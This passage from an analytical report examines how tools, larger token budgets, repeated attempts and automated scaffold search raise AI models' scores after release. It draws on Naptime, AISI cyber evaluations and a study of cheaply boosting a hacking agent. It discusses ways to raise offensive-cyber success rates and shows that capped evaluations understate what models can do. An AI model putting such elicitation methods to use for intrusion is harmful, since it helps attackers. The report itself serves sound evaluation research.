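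The table gives average scores between 0 and 1. In the columns without tools, the models used Meta's original prompt. The memory tests come from a corrected version that Glazunov and Brand made after finding an easy, unintended solution to some of the problems.

| Test | Model | One attempt, no tools | One attempt, Naptime | Best of 20, no tools | Best of 20, Naptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
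| Buffer overflow | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.71 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Buffer overflow | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.39 |
| Memory corruption | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.47 |
| Memory corruption | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.58 |

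Glazunov and Brand advertised an improvement of up to 20 times by comparing the 0.05 that Meta had published for GPT-4 Turbo, from one attempt, with the 1.00 that the model reached in Naptime over repeated attempts. With equal numbers of attempts, Naptime multiplied the score by about 35 for one attempt (a gain of 0.69) and by 5 for twenty (a gain of 0.80). The tools clearly mattered a great deal, but a ratio over a baseline near zero is a poor measure of how much.

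More attempts would not have closed the gap, because every success without tools on the buffer overflow tests was partial. A partial success earned half a point, and a model could get one with an input of roughly the right length. Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off around 0.50 however many attempts the models made.

The comparison doesn't isolate the tools, though. Naptime also let the models reason in writing and take up to 16 steps, and Meta's prompt allowed neither. Neither Meta's prompt nor Naptime's said that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with Naptime's tools rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over twenty attempts.

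As with chain of thought, the more capable model gained more from Naptime. With one attempt at the buffer overflow tests, GPT-4 Turbo gained 69 points and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 3. On the memory tests, two of the four models did slightly worse with tools when they had one attempt. Using Naptime requires several calls in the right order, and a mistake in any of them can waste the run. Glazunov and Brand concluded that a model needs a certain level of ability before a complex set of tools helps, which fits GPT-3.5 Turbo's tiny gains.

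Tools that check a model's work help most where a computer can determine whether an attempt succeeded. For example, software can detect whether a program crashes, and a proof checker can verify a proof. There is no equally quick test for a laboratory plan, so I expect these tools to add more in hacking than in biology.

Naptime led to Big Sleep, a Google system based on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Willison's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* reports that it found a previously unknown flaw in SQLite, a real database program, in time for the developers to fix it before release. The system looked for variants of known flaws, which suits a language model better than an open-ended hunt. The Big Sleep team called its results highly experimental. Hasnain's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* quotes the team's view that a target-specific fuzzer, a program that feeds software huge numbers of automatically generated inputs,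 would probably have been at least as effective. Both projects used models that are now long out of date, but they are still evidence that a benchmark result of "unable" can come from the test set-up, since the same weights scored 0.02 in Meta's format and 0.71 in Google's.

### The power to act on other systems

Some tasks require actions rather than a written answer. For example, an office worker might ask an agent to move a customer's open complaint to another department and email the customer about it. The model calls a lookup tool with the customer's name, and the scaffold returns an identification number. The model passes that number to a second tool to find the complaint, then calls a third to change the department and a fourth to send the email. Each call reads or changes a real record, and a test can check the database afterwards for the change.

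Without the tools, any model scores zero, because text alone cannot alter a database. Comparing scores with and without tools is therefore uninformative, as it was for the laboratory agent that Boiko and colleagues built. Evaluators can usefully ask which tools an agent needs and how well it chooses among them. Ke, Patil and colleagues (2026) report in *EvoHarnessBench* that an average task requires about seven tools in the office tasks of *EnterpriseOps-Gym* and the professional software tasks of *Agents' Last Exam*, while the largest catalogue holds 178. Current agents find this hard. GPT-5 completed 30% of the office tasks and 12% of the professional software tasks.

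A developer can build a mock database or mail server for its release evaluation. It can't include a tool that nobody has built yet.

### How new tools reach an old model

Connecting tools used to be laborious because each scaffold had its own way of describing and calling a tool. Connecting 11 scaffolds to 500 tools would take 5,500 connectors. With a shared format, each scaffold and each tool needs only one connector, or 511 in total. Anthropic published such a format, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), in November 2024.

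A tool's maker runs a small program called an MCP server. When a user adds the server to a scaffold, the scaffold requests a list of the server's tools and receives each tool's name, a plain-language description and the inputs it expects. The scaffold puts this list into the model's input. To use a tool, the model writes a call in the stated form, and the scaffold passes it to the server, which runs the tool and returns the result.

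The model learns about a tool by reading its description, so the tool need not appear in the model's training data. Someone could write an MCP server for a new chemistry program in 2028 and connect it the same day to a model whose weights date from 2026. In the notation of the first section, the server would enlarge *K*₁ for every model that a compatible scaffold can run.

Barbaste and colleagues found in July 2026 that eight of the eleven coding agents they studied supported MCP, about twenty months after its publication. Nine supported a similar standard for skills, which are files of written instructions that an agent can open when a task calls for them. Registries and marketplaces for skills and plugins had also appeared. These counts measure developer support, not use, and the eleven agents are prominent products, not a random sample. Even without MCP, a scaffold that offers only a command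 line, such as mini-SWE-agent, can run any program installed alongside it.

When a model runs behind an API, the descriptions and results of these tools pass through the developer's servers as text, so the developer can monitor them.

Tool descriptions also take up room in the model's input. Claude Code, which has 43 built-in tools, loads some of their descriptions only when the model needs them. An agent connected to hundreds of tools has to find the right one among many irrelevant ones.

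### When more tools make an agent worse

Ke and colleagues built their benchmark to measure this loss in performance. They divided the tools that their 802 tasks require into stages and released the most commonly needed ones first. Each task entered the test once all its required tools were available. They then did the same with skills and with helper agents, each of which controls one group of tools and takes instructions from a lead agent. They never removed anything. At every stage, an agent with no memory of earlier stages attempted both the new tasks and all the old ones. Because the model's weights, the old tasks and everything those tasks required stayed the same, any loss on the old tasks came from the additions.

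They measured the loss with a quantity called backward transfer. Let *P*ₜ,ᵢ be the pass rate, at stage *t*, on the *n*ᵢ tasks that entered at stage *i*, and let *T* be the final stage. Then:

backward transfer = Σ *n*ᵢ(*P*_T,ᵢ − *P*ᵢ,ᵢ) / Σ *n*ᵢ, summed over every stage before the last

If an agent passes 10 of 20 tasks when they first appear and 8 of the same 20 at the end, its pass rate falls by 10 percentage points, a relative loss of 20%.

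The table shows the results for GPT-5. The first two columns give the pass rates on the office tasks and the exam tasks when the agent had only what each task required. The next two give the same rates when it had the whole collection. The last column gives the largest loss on earlier tasks in any test without memory.

| What grew | Office, only what is needed | Exam, only what is needed | Office, everything | Exam, everything | Largest loss on earlier tasks |
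|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 26.0% | 11.6% | 30.2% | 12.2% | 5.3% |
| Skills | 18.9% | 7.4% | 18.9% | 8.3% | 4.0% |
| Helper agents | 6.5% | 5.3% | 8.8% | 4.2% | 34.7% |

The 34.7% drop comes from GPT-5 in Codex on the exam tasks, as the number of helpers grew from 2 to 24 over six stages. The drop must be relative, because the agent passed only 4 or 5% of these tasks to begin with. Ke and colleagues also call it relative, although the formula in their appendix is a plain difference. The agent therefore lost about a third of its earlier successes. A 5% pass rate on the 63 exam tasks is about three tasks, so the drop amounts to roughly one task per run. It is also the largest of many comparisons, and the largest result tends to reflect chance as well as any real effect. An overview diagram in the same paper gives bigger drops, of 12.1% for tools, 13.8% for skills and 46.4% for helpers,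 presumably from another calculation.

The pass rates in the table show a milder effect. With the full catalogue, GPT-5 solved more of the office tasks than it did with only the tools the benchmark listed as necessary, but it used nearly three times as many tokens. Its average score on the exam tasks, which gives partial credit, fell from 34.6 to 30.0. Adding skills made almost no difference because GPT-5 opened hardly any of them. GPT-5.5, a newer model, opened 82% of the skills it received in a simpler test, so a library that has no effect on one model may help or mislead the next. Bad instructions can lower the pass rate. With skills it had written after a single attempt at a task, GPT-5 had a pass rate of 11.5%, compared with 16.9% with an empty library.

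The losses have different causes. According to the project website for Salesforce Research's *EvoHarnessBench*, extra tools give a model more actions to choose from, skills have to be found and opened, and helpers have to be coordinated. Ke and colleagues examined office tasks that an agent had solved but later failed as the pool of helpers grew. The agent had seldom turned to irrelevant new helpers. More often, it had stopped calling some of the helpers that had made its earlier attempt succeed. Even among runs that reached every required helper, 78 to 86% failed.

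An agent can recover some of the lost performance without changes to its weights. When the agent kept short written lessons from earlier practice tasks, its pass rate on the office tasks with the full tool catalogue rose from 30.2% to 38.6%. With skills, however, the same method led to a drop in the pass rate to 4.4%.

These results suggest that connecting more tools can lower a model's score, so a customer whose assistant has hundreds of them may see worse performance than the release evaluation found. But headroom depends on the best score that anyone can achieve, and extra tools can't lower that, because a person seeking it can disconnect whichever tools get in the way. Finding the best combination takes work, however. On the office tasks, GPT-5 did worse with only the tools that the benchmark marked as necessary, an obvious subset to try, than with all of them.

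## How larger token budgets and repeated attempts raise success

With Naptime's tools, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 on the buffer overflow tests in one attempt and 1.00 when the best of twenty attempts counted. The weights, scaffold and tools were the same, and only the budget *b* grew. Any customer can raise the budget after a release by running the model many times or letting each run go on for longer, which takes money but little engineering skill.

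### What repeated attempts add

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* each time it starts afresh, and somebody can reliably tell whether an attempt succeeded. All *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If a model succeeds on each independent attempt with probability *p* = 0.1, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* = 20 attempts is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. A model that usually fails on a single attempt will therefore probably succeed at least once for someone who can make twenty.

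Putting a benchmark average into the formula can overstate the gain from repeated attempts. A model that always solves one task in ten and never solves the others averages 10%, but repeated attempts don't raise its score. The table shows three models that all score 10% in one attempt.

| Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every task | 10% | 41% | 88% | 99% |
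| Spread evenly between 0% and 20% | 10% | 39% | 76% | 90% |
| 100% on one task in ten, 0% on the rest | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, tested the formula on small models attempting 128 maths problems and larger models facing 159 harmful prompts. On each individual problem, the failure rate fell exponentially with the number of attempts, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across all problems fell much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates stayed unsolved long after the rest. The second row of the table follows this slower pattern, and doubling the attempts roughly halves the remaining failures. In the first row, doubling the attempts squares the failure rate, which falls from 12% after twenty attempts to 1.5% after forty.

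An evaluator can tell the first row from the third by running each task five times and counting how many tasks the model solves at least once. Five runs usually miss rare successes. If *p* is 1%, all five will fail 95% of the time, but 300 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest fitting a curve to the spread of success rates, including those too small to measure directly, to forecast the result of many attempts. On synthetic data, this took 100 to 10,000 times less computing than extrapolating the average. The forecast still depends on a guess about tasks that the model has never solved.

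### Recognising a success

Twenty answers are of little use to someone who can't tell which is right, since picking one at random gives the same 10% chance of success as a single attempt. An unreliable check helps only up to a limit. If it accepts every right answer and 5% of the wrong ones, each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 4.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. Someone who stops at the first accepted answer will then have a right one at most 69% of the time, however many attempts they make.

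Repeated attempts, like the checking tools in Naptime, should therefore help more in hacking than in laboratory work. But real targets, unlike benchmarks, don't reset. A failed intrusion can alert a defender and make the next one less likely to succeed, but the formula assumes that *p* stays the same.

### Longer attempts

More tokens in a single run let an agent read more of its environment, abandon an approach that fails, and test and fix its work. Several short runs can't always replace one long run. If the shortest solution to a task takes 3 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million each will all fail, while one run of 10 million could succeed.

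But an agent on a long run can also stick with an early mistake that a fresh start would avoid. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) reports that agents working on open-ended tasks improved quickly at first, then fell behind independent attempts that used the same number of tokens. Human contestants in historical data kept improving. METR (2026) likewise draws curves of score against spending that flatten sooner for agents than for people, but adds that this could change.

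The length of run an agent needs depends on the task. AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the time a skilled person needs for a task with the fewest tokens that any agent used to solve it, across 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cyber tasks. Tokens rose with human time, from roughly thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week of work. AISI describes the relationship as a power law with an exponent of about 0.7 to 1.0, where 1 would mean that ten times the human time takes ten times the tokens. The round figures imply a steeper rise, so they are best read as orders of magnitude. *Think Fast* (2026), using a different measure, found that ten times the human time goes with about 15 times as many reasoning tokens.

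With a fixed token budget, models fail first on the longest tasks. AISI estimates that one of its simulated network attacks, The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. Task length only loosely predicts how many tokens a model needs, though. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved AISI's six longest narrow cyber tasks, which AISI estimates at eight hours or more each, on every run with only 2.5 million tokens.

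### AISI's experiment on seven benchmarks

The most careful test of token budgets so far comes from AISI. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. Adding earlier results from two cyber benchmarks brought the total to 12 models. Every model in the main experiment used the same ReAct scaffold.

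The team changed three things at once. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, or up to 100 million on the cyber tests. Compaction kept long runs going. The model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, although the run ended if it kept submitting the same one. In half of the main runs, the scaffold reported whether each submission was right (or, on the medical benchmark, how many points it had earned). In the other half, it confirmed only that the answer had been saved. The model had five runs per task in each condition.

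The table compares scores at the largest budget with scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use. Where typical budgets vary, it uses the top of the range. The last column gives each gain in points per tenfold increase in tokens.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (12 hard maths problems) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
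| Humanity's Last Exam (100 expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (86 command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (100 software repairs) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (100 medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

McFadyen and colleagues conclude that scores on the two software benchmarks have little room to improve beyond typical budgets. For TerminalBench, that is true only because the typical budget was already close to the largest one they tried. Its score was rising nearly as fast as the FrontierMath score for each tenfold increase in budget. AISI's summary of the work reports that performance on the two software benchmarks rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. That figure better reflects what a customer on a small budget would gain by spending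 more. The FrontierMath and Last Exam gains varied a great deal between models, and the maths results rest on only twelve problems.

### Why HealthBench stopped early

All six models reached a plateau on HealthBench within 16,000 tokens. In this benchmark, a model replies to a medical conversation, and a judge model scores the reply against criteria that physicians wrote. The models had no tools, so they could not gather new evidence about whether a reply was good. Every run without feedback ended because the model kept submitting the same answer. AISI thinks that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and little where feedback is weak or absent. McFadyen and colleagues add that the models may lack the medical knowledge, that the judge may not distinguish good replies from better ones, or that the scaffold may be poorly suited to the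 task.

Separate attempts did raise the HealthBench score, however. When the team split the same total budget over ten independent runs, the share of conversations with at least one reply scoring above the median of 0.38 rose from 50% to 78%.

Part of that gain probably comes from errors by the judge model. When two stronger judge models agreed on a submission, the experiment's judge scored it more than 0.2 too high 17% of the time and more than 0.2 too low 18% of the time. McFadyen and colleagues argue that such errors cancel out, which is true of an average, but one score that is too high is enough to make the best of ten replies count as good. The judge was much more reliable on Humanity's Last Exam, where it accepted only one of 2,186 wrong answers. False passes could therefore add at most about 0.5 points over ten attempts, so the rise there from 42% to 61% is largely real. On the other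 three benchmarks, splitting the budget added only 3 to 6 points.

### The effect of telling the model whether it is right

Feedback from the scaffold on whether each answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated submissions raised the score by 25 points with feedback and 9 points without it. On SWE-Bench Pro, the gains were 16 points with feedback and 13 without. Feedback made no significant difference to eventual success on the other three benchmarks. Outside a benchmark, users can get such feedback only if they have a test to run.

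Both conditions counted a run as successful if any of its submissions was correct, even when the model got no feedback on which one. Scoring only the first or last submission lowered the results on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good reply and then replaced it with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro results did not drop, because the models kept their correct repairs. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks. The scores without feedback therefore show what a user could get with a good way of choosing among the answers, rather than by taking the last one.

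### Newer models use more tokens well

Newer models scored higher at the largest budgets on every benchmark except HealthBench, where release date made almost no difference. They solved harder tasks and were more reliable on the tasks within their reach, but their token savings were less consistent. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, stopped improving early as budgets grew, while later models generally kept improving.

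The newest models also benefited less from splitting a token budget across several runs. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 all did worse on FrontierMath with ten short runs than with one long run. An evaluator who saves money by replacing a long run with several short ones may therefore underestimate the newest models, which matter most for release decisions.

It is less clear whether each extra token helps a newer model more. McFadyen and colleagues found that scores rose more steeply with budget for newer models on the cyber tasks, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, but they found little or no such trend on the other three benchmarks they compared. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, an analysis by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found no consistent trend in the gain per token. In its data, newer models performed better at a given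 budget and the largest useful budget grew, but performance reached a plateau in every release period. The two sets of results are compatible if the main change in newer models is that they keep improving up to larger budgets.

MIRI also estimated that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute took roughly 25 times more compute when the model ran. Large token budgets can therefore partly substitute for a bigger model.

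### Cyber tasks and the cap of 2.5 million tokens

For *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the evaluation company Irregular each ran private hacking exercises with much larger token budgets than usual. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Success rates rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the budget doubled, and all ten models in a later analysis by McFadyen and colleagues were still improving at 50 million. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, which could put it past a capability threshold.

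A run at the full budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 tasks would cost about $3,550, a small sum for a company deciding whether to release a frontier model, and for many attackers. If an attempt costs $10 and succeeds 10% of the time, a success costs $100 on average. Irregular proposes using this cost per success to choose a budget. The cost per success is high for short runs, which rarely succeed, then falls as the budget grows, and rises again once extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success suits someone who wants value for money, but an evaluator looking for the limit of a model's ability needs a much larger one.

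AISI nevertheless caps its regular measurements of progress at 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says that the cap and the simple scaffold understate what models can do. AISI keeps the cap so that old and new models can be compared, and because success rates without it were too high to calculate a time horizon. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every run with the cap, and all six on every run without it. Like ARC Prize's Standard harness, AISI's set-up is built for comparing models and gives a poor estimate of the most they can do.

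AISI later estimated 80% time horizons at 50 million tokens. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 for the best current models. The 14-hour figure is doubtful because the longest task in the suite was 12 hours when AISI described it in May 2026. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the figure is an extrapolation. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A small token cap can therefore understate both each model's ability and the progress between models.

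### What falling prices do to a fixed model

When token prices fall, a fixed sum of money buys more tokens, which raises a model's success rate even though its weights, scaffold and tools stay the same. In AISI's example, a model's success rate rises from 5% to 30% as its budget grows from 2 million to 50 million tokens. That is 4.6 doublings, with an average gain of about 5.4 percentage points each. If the token price halves, the same money buys twice as many tokens and the success rate rises by about 5 points.

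AISI expects capabilities that are prohibitively expensive today to become accessible in this way. Price data only weakly support this for a model that has already been released. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) tracked 21,024 posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that a provider's list price for a given model fell by only about 7% a year. In the example, that adds half a point a year.

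The price of a given level of capability fell much faster, by about 40% a year (uncertainty range 10% to 59%). But all of that decline came from new models that offered more capability for a similar price. Most of it happened in a few months of 2025, and Zhu's index did not fall between January and July 2026.

List prices leave out discounts, which may have grown. Zhu's 7% figure also tracks each listing separately, so it would miss a new company offering the same open-weight model for less than existing hosts do. People who run open weights on their own machines benefit from cheaper hardware even if list prices stay the same. The token budget that a given sum buys for an unchanged model is therefore likely to grow faster if the model's weights are public.

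Evidence is divided on how fast the cost of completing a task, rather than the price per token, is falling. Epoch AI reports that in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, and that in December GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at around a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. Zhu cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman of about thirteenfold a year since 2023. Zhu's own figures don't establish a quality-adjusted fall in the price per completed task, since every interval includes zero. This test is weak because it applies token counts from a single measurement in the summer of 2026 to earlier months, and covers only 14 of the 87 models on Emberson and Roodman's cost frontier. It can't rule out the steep fall that they report.

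Even if that steep fall is real, it comes largely from newer models, each of which should have had its own release evaluation. For an old model behind an API, list prices probably matter less than how much people spend and how many tokens the scaffold wastes. People may spend more, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes much of the progress on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, to more expensive runs, though it found little such effect on a software and a mathematics benchmark. Scaffolds can also waste fewer tokens. Even a tenth of the 40-fold difference between coding scaffolds would allow two more doublings of the token budget, far more than a year of falling list prices would.

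## How automated search finds better scaffolds

Users can also put extra tokens into improving the scaffold instead of making more attempts at a task. They can have a model rewrite an agent's prompts, tools and control code, test each version and keep the best. Engineers have mostly done this by hand, reading records of failed runs and fixing the faults they found. Automation saves most of that labour. It also suits people who rent a model, because the scaffold is often the only part of the agent they can change, as *Self-Evolving Agent Harnesses via Gated Semantic Quality-Diversity* (2026) points out.

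### The search loop

A search involves a target model, which does the tasks, and an optimiser, usually a coding agent, which edits the program around the target model. The target model's weights stay fixed. One model can play both parts. A typical search goes like this:

1. Start from a working scaffold and divide the tasks into training, validation and test sets.
2. Run the agent on training tasks and save the score and a full record of each run.
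3. Have the optimiser read the failed runs and change a prompt, a tool or the control code.
4. Run the changed agent on training tasks.
5. Keep the change if the score rises, and otherwise return to the earlier version.
6. Repeat from step 3 until the evaluation budget runs out.
7. Choose the version with the best validation score and run it on the test tasks.

*VeRO* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) describes software built at Scale AI for running automated searches for better scaffolds. In one case, the target agent had crashed or timed out on 41 of 89 command-line tasks. Two of three searches traced 11 of the crashes to the same bug in the code that read the model's tool calls.

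In the notation of the first section, the search looks for the scaffold *s* and tools *t* that

maximise E[*S*(*w*, *s*, *t*, *b*)] on new tasks, subject to *n* ≤ *B*

Here E is the average over tasks and repeated runs, *n* is the number of evaluations used and *B* is the search budget. The weights *w* and the token budget per task *b* stay fixed. The optimiser has no access to the new tasks, so it maximises the training score instead, which can rise without any real improvement.

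### Why the check of success must be cheap and reliable

Every pass through the loop requires a new evaluation, and evaluations are noisy. Running the 89 command-line tasks once with Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, cost Ursekar and colleagues about $180, or $2 a task. *What Does a Harness Buy?* estimates that detecting a 5-point gain four times in five takes about 445 tasks. At $2 a task, testing twenty candidate scaffolds and the original on that many tasks each would cost about $19,000. When evaluations cost almost nothing, the optimiser can try hundreds of changes and keep those that score best, but when they are expensive, it has to infer good changes from a few failures.

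An unreliable check is worse than an expensive one, because the search keeps changes that only look like improvements. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran five rounds of search on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with three models. When the optimiser judged the runs itself without test results, the average score fell from 68.2% to 67.4%, and GPT-5.4's fell from 75.3% to 69.7%. Having the model make five attempts and choose one raised the average to 72.3%.

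When the search could use test results, it raised the average from 67.6% to 69.7%, but making five attempts at each task and using the tests to pick a successful one reached 82.0%. This comparison puts the search at a disadvantage, because a better scaffold could also be used on tasks that have no tests. Wang and colleagues therefore also searched on 45 tasks, chose a version using 10 others and tested it on the remaining 34. The average was 63.2% both before and after the search. The models may have had little to gain, since a command line and a basic prompt are already enough for most of the tasks they can solve.

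Hacking meets the condition unusually well, and the possible profits can pay for a long search.

### What an attacker can change on a small budget

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured how far an attacker could improve a hacking agent without outside knowledge or a stronger model. The agent used Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight model that is now old. The attacker could make five changes, only one of which alters the model's weights.

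| Change | Weights | When the attacker pays for it |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts at the same task | Unchanged | During the attack |
| More rounds of action within an attempt | Unchanged | During the attack |
| A new task prompt after each failed attempt | Unchanged | During the attack |
| A new workflow, which the model designs itself | Unchanged | Beforehand, on practice tasks |
| Fine-tuning on the model's own successful runs | Changed | Beforehand, on practice tasks |

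The main test was InterCode CTF, a set of exercises from a hacking competition for high school students, in which the agent has to find hidden text. Wei and colleagues used 54 exercises for practice and 36 for the test. The original agent solved 58% of the test exercises in one attempt. With eight hours on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40%, to at least 81%. The computing cost less than $36.

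The best method was rewriting the prompt after each failure, so the largest gain came without changing the weights. Part of the gain came from having several attempts, since the baseline had only one. But prompt rewriting also beat the same number of repeated attempts without rewriting, because the model could use what it had learned from the failures.

If the target doesn't reset after a failure, the attacker has to improve the agent beforehand, which takes more computing. Redesigning the workflow is the change closest to the search loop above, and it produced better workflows. But scores varied a lot between versions, and the reported score is the best of those tried, so some of the rise is probably luck. Fine-tuning on just 33 successful runs also raised the test score. Longer fine-tuning made the model's attempts more alike, so additional attempts helped less.

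The exercises were easy and the model was weak by current standards, so the 40% can't be assumed to hold for a frontier model. Wei and colleagues also looked at seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's tests of o3 and Anthropic's of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some had allowed more attempts or more rounds, but the more worrying finding is that none had let the agent refine its prompts or workflow.

### Coding agents as optimisers

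In March 2026, Ursekar and colleagues reported 105 searches, running seven optimiser configurations three times on each of five benchmarks. A later version of the work added 15 runs of GEPA, a competing method that edits prompts. The optimisers used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2-Codex, and each could run eight evaluations. The target model was always GPT-4.1 mini. The table gives the average scores in percent.

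| Benchmark | Type of task | Starting agent | Average of the seven configurations | Best all-round configuration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | Tool use | 7 | 15 | 26 |
| TAU-Bench Retail | Tool use | 38 | 46 | 55 |
| SimpleQA | Tool use (looking up facts) | 61 | 68 | 73 |
| GPQA | Reasoning | 60 | 62 | 64 |
| MATH | Reasoning | 87 | 88 | 86 |

The searches raised GPT-4.1 mini's scores by about 8 points on the tool-use tasks, where a new tool can supply a fact or an action that the model's weights lack. They added almost nothing on the reasoning tasks, even with the larger budget of 32 evaluations.

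The gains also depended on a weak starting point. The GAIA agent, for instance, began with no tools. In a separate experiment, Ursekar and colleagues improved two agents, and the largest gains were 10.5 to 13.3 points for a minimal agent and 4.5 to 6.9 points for a more developed one.

After the first round of changes, the optimisers edited prompts in more than half of all rounds, and the variety of their changes dropped. This probably limited the scores. An optimiser that could change only prompts, tool descriptions and settings raised the average score across the five benchmarks from 50% to 54%, while the best configuration, which could change everything, reached 61%.

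Ursekar and colleagues tested whether the gains carried over to other models by putting those models in scaffolds tuned for GPT-4.1 mini. Scores rose in 12 of 22 tests, fell in 9 and stayed the same in 1. Six of the nine falls involved scaffolds that had barely helped GPT-4.1 mini. Excluding those six tests, 12 of 16 scores rose, though mostly by 8 points or less. The exception was a scaffold for customer-service tasks, which raised GPT-4.1 from 55% to 79% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 59% to 81%. Tuning for one task can also hurt performance on another. One search added an elaborate verification tool that raised the GAIA score by almost 6 points but lowered the SimpleQA score by almost 18.

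Newer optimisers do better. *HarnessOpt-Bench* (Ursekar, Shanker and colleagues, 2026) gave five newer models the same job, without access to the test tasks. It measured the share of the possible improvement that each search achieved, (*final score* − *starting score*) / (1 − *starting score*), so going from 40% to 58% counts as 0.30. On tasks about office documents, Claude Opus 5 achieved 0.63 and GPT-5.6 Terra only 0.14 in the same coding scaffold. On command-line tasks, the best result was 0.29. The starting scaffolds were deliberately untuned, so these figures are weak evidence of how much a search would improve a good one. They show that the result depends on the optimiser as well as the target model, so an old model's scores could rise again when a better optimiser comes out.

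### Models that write their own scaffolds

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* tested whether models could build and improve their own scaffolds, using the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games. Nine combinations of model and reasoning effort each built three scaffolds, starting from little more than documentation and a program for calling the model. The model played five development games with each scaffold, read the records and revised the code, then repeated the process once, with no human edits. The researchers ran all 81 versions on the five development games and on 20 games not used in the revisions, for a total of 2,025 evaluations.

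After two revisions, the average score had risen by 8.42 points on the development games and by 2.80 points on the unseen ones, so about two-thirds of the apparent improvement did not carry over. The 95% interval for the gain on unseen games runs from −1.44 to 7.35, so the true effect could be nothing or a useful gain. Scores on the unseen games rose in 15 of the 27 lineages and fell in 12. Some of this variation is noise, since ten evaluations of one unchanged scaffold had a standard deviation of 4 points.

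A single revision could change a scaffold's score substantially. One scaffold for GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 29 to 54 points on the unseen games after the model changed how it handled memory, observations and the limit on actions. Another fell from 44 to 22 after the model replaced a continuing conversation with separate calls and short notes. The second scaffold cost less than a quarter as much to run, but it had lost the context that the game scores depend on.

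The models never used step 5 of the loop. They could have left a scaffold unchanged, but each of the 54 revisions changed at least 84 lines of code. If the researchers had always used the version with the best development score instead of the last version, the average gain on unseen games would have been 4.53 points, with an interval from 0.81 to 8.68. They came up with this rule after seeing the results, so it still needs a fresh test.

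First attempts varied far more than revisions did, scoring from 0 to 97 on the unseen games. GPT-6 Astra's own scaffolds finally scored between 92.6 and 97.6, close to the model's official score with a simple scaffold that retains reasoning. Claude Opus 5 at extra-high effort averaged only about 40, while a scaffold developed with human guidance scored 100 with the same model and setting. Human guidance explains only part of this gap, because the guided scaffold also kept the complete record of play and its makers chose between versions using all the public games.

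### Longer searches

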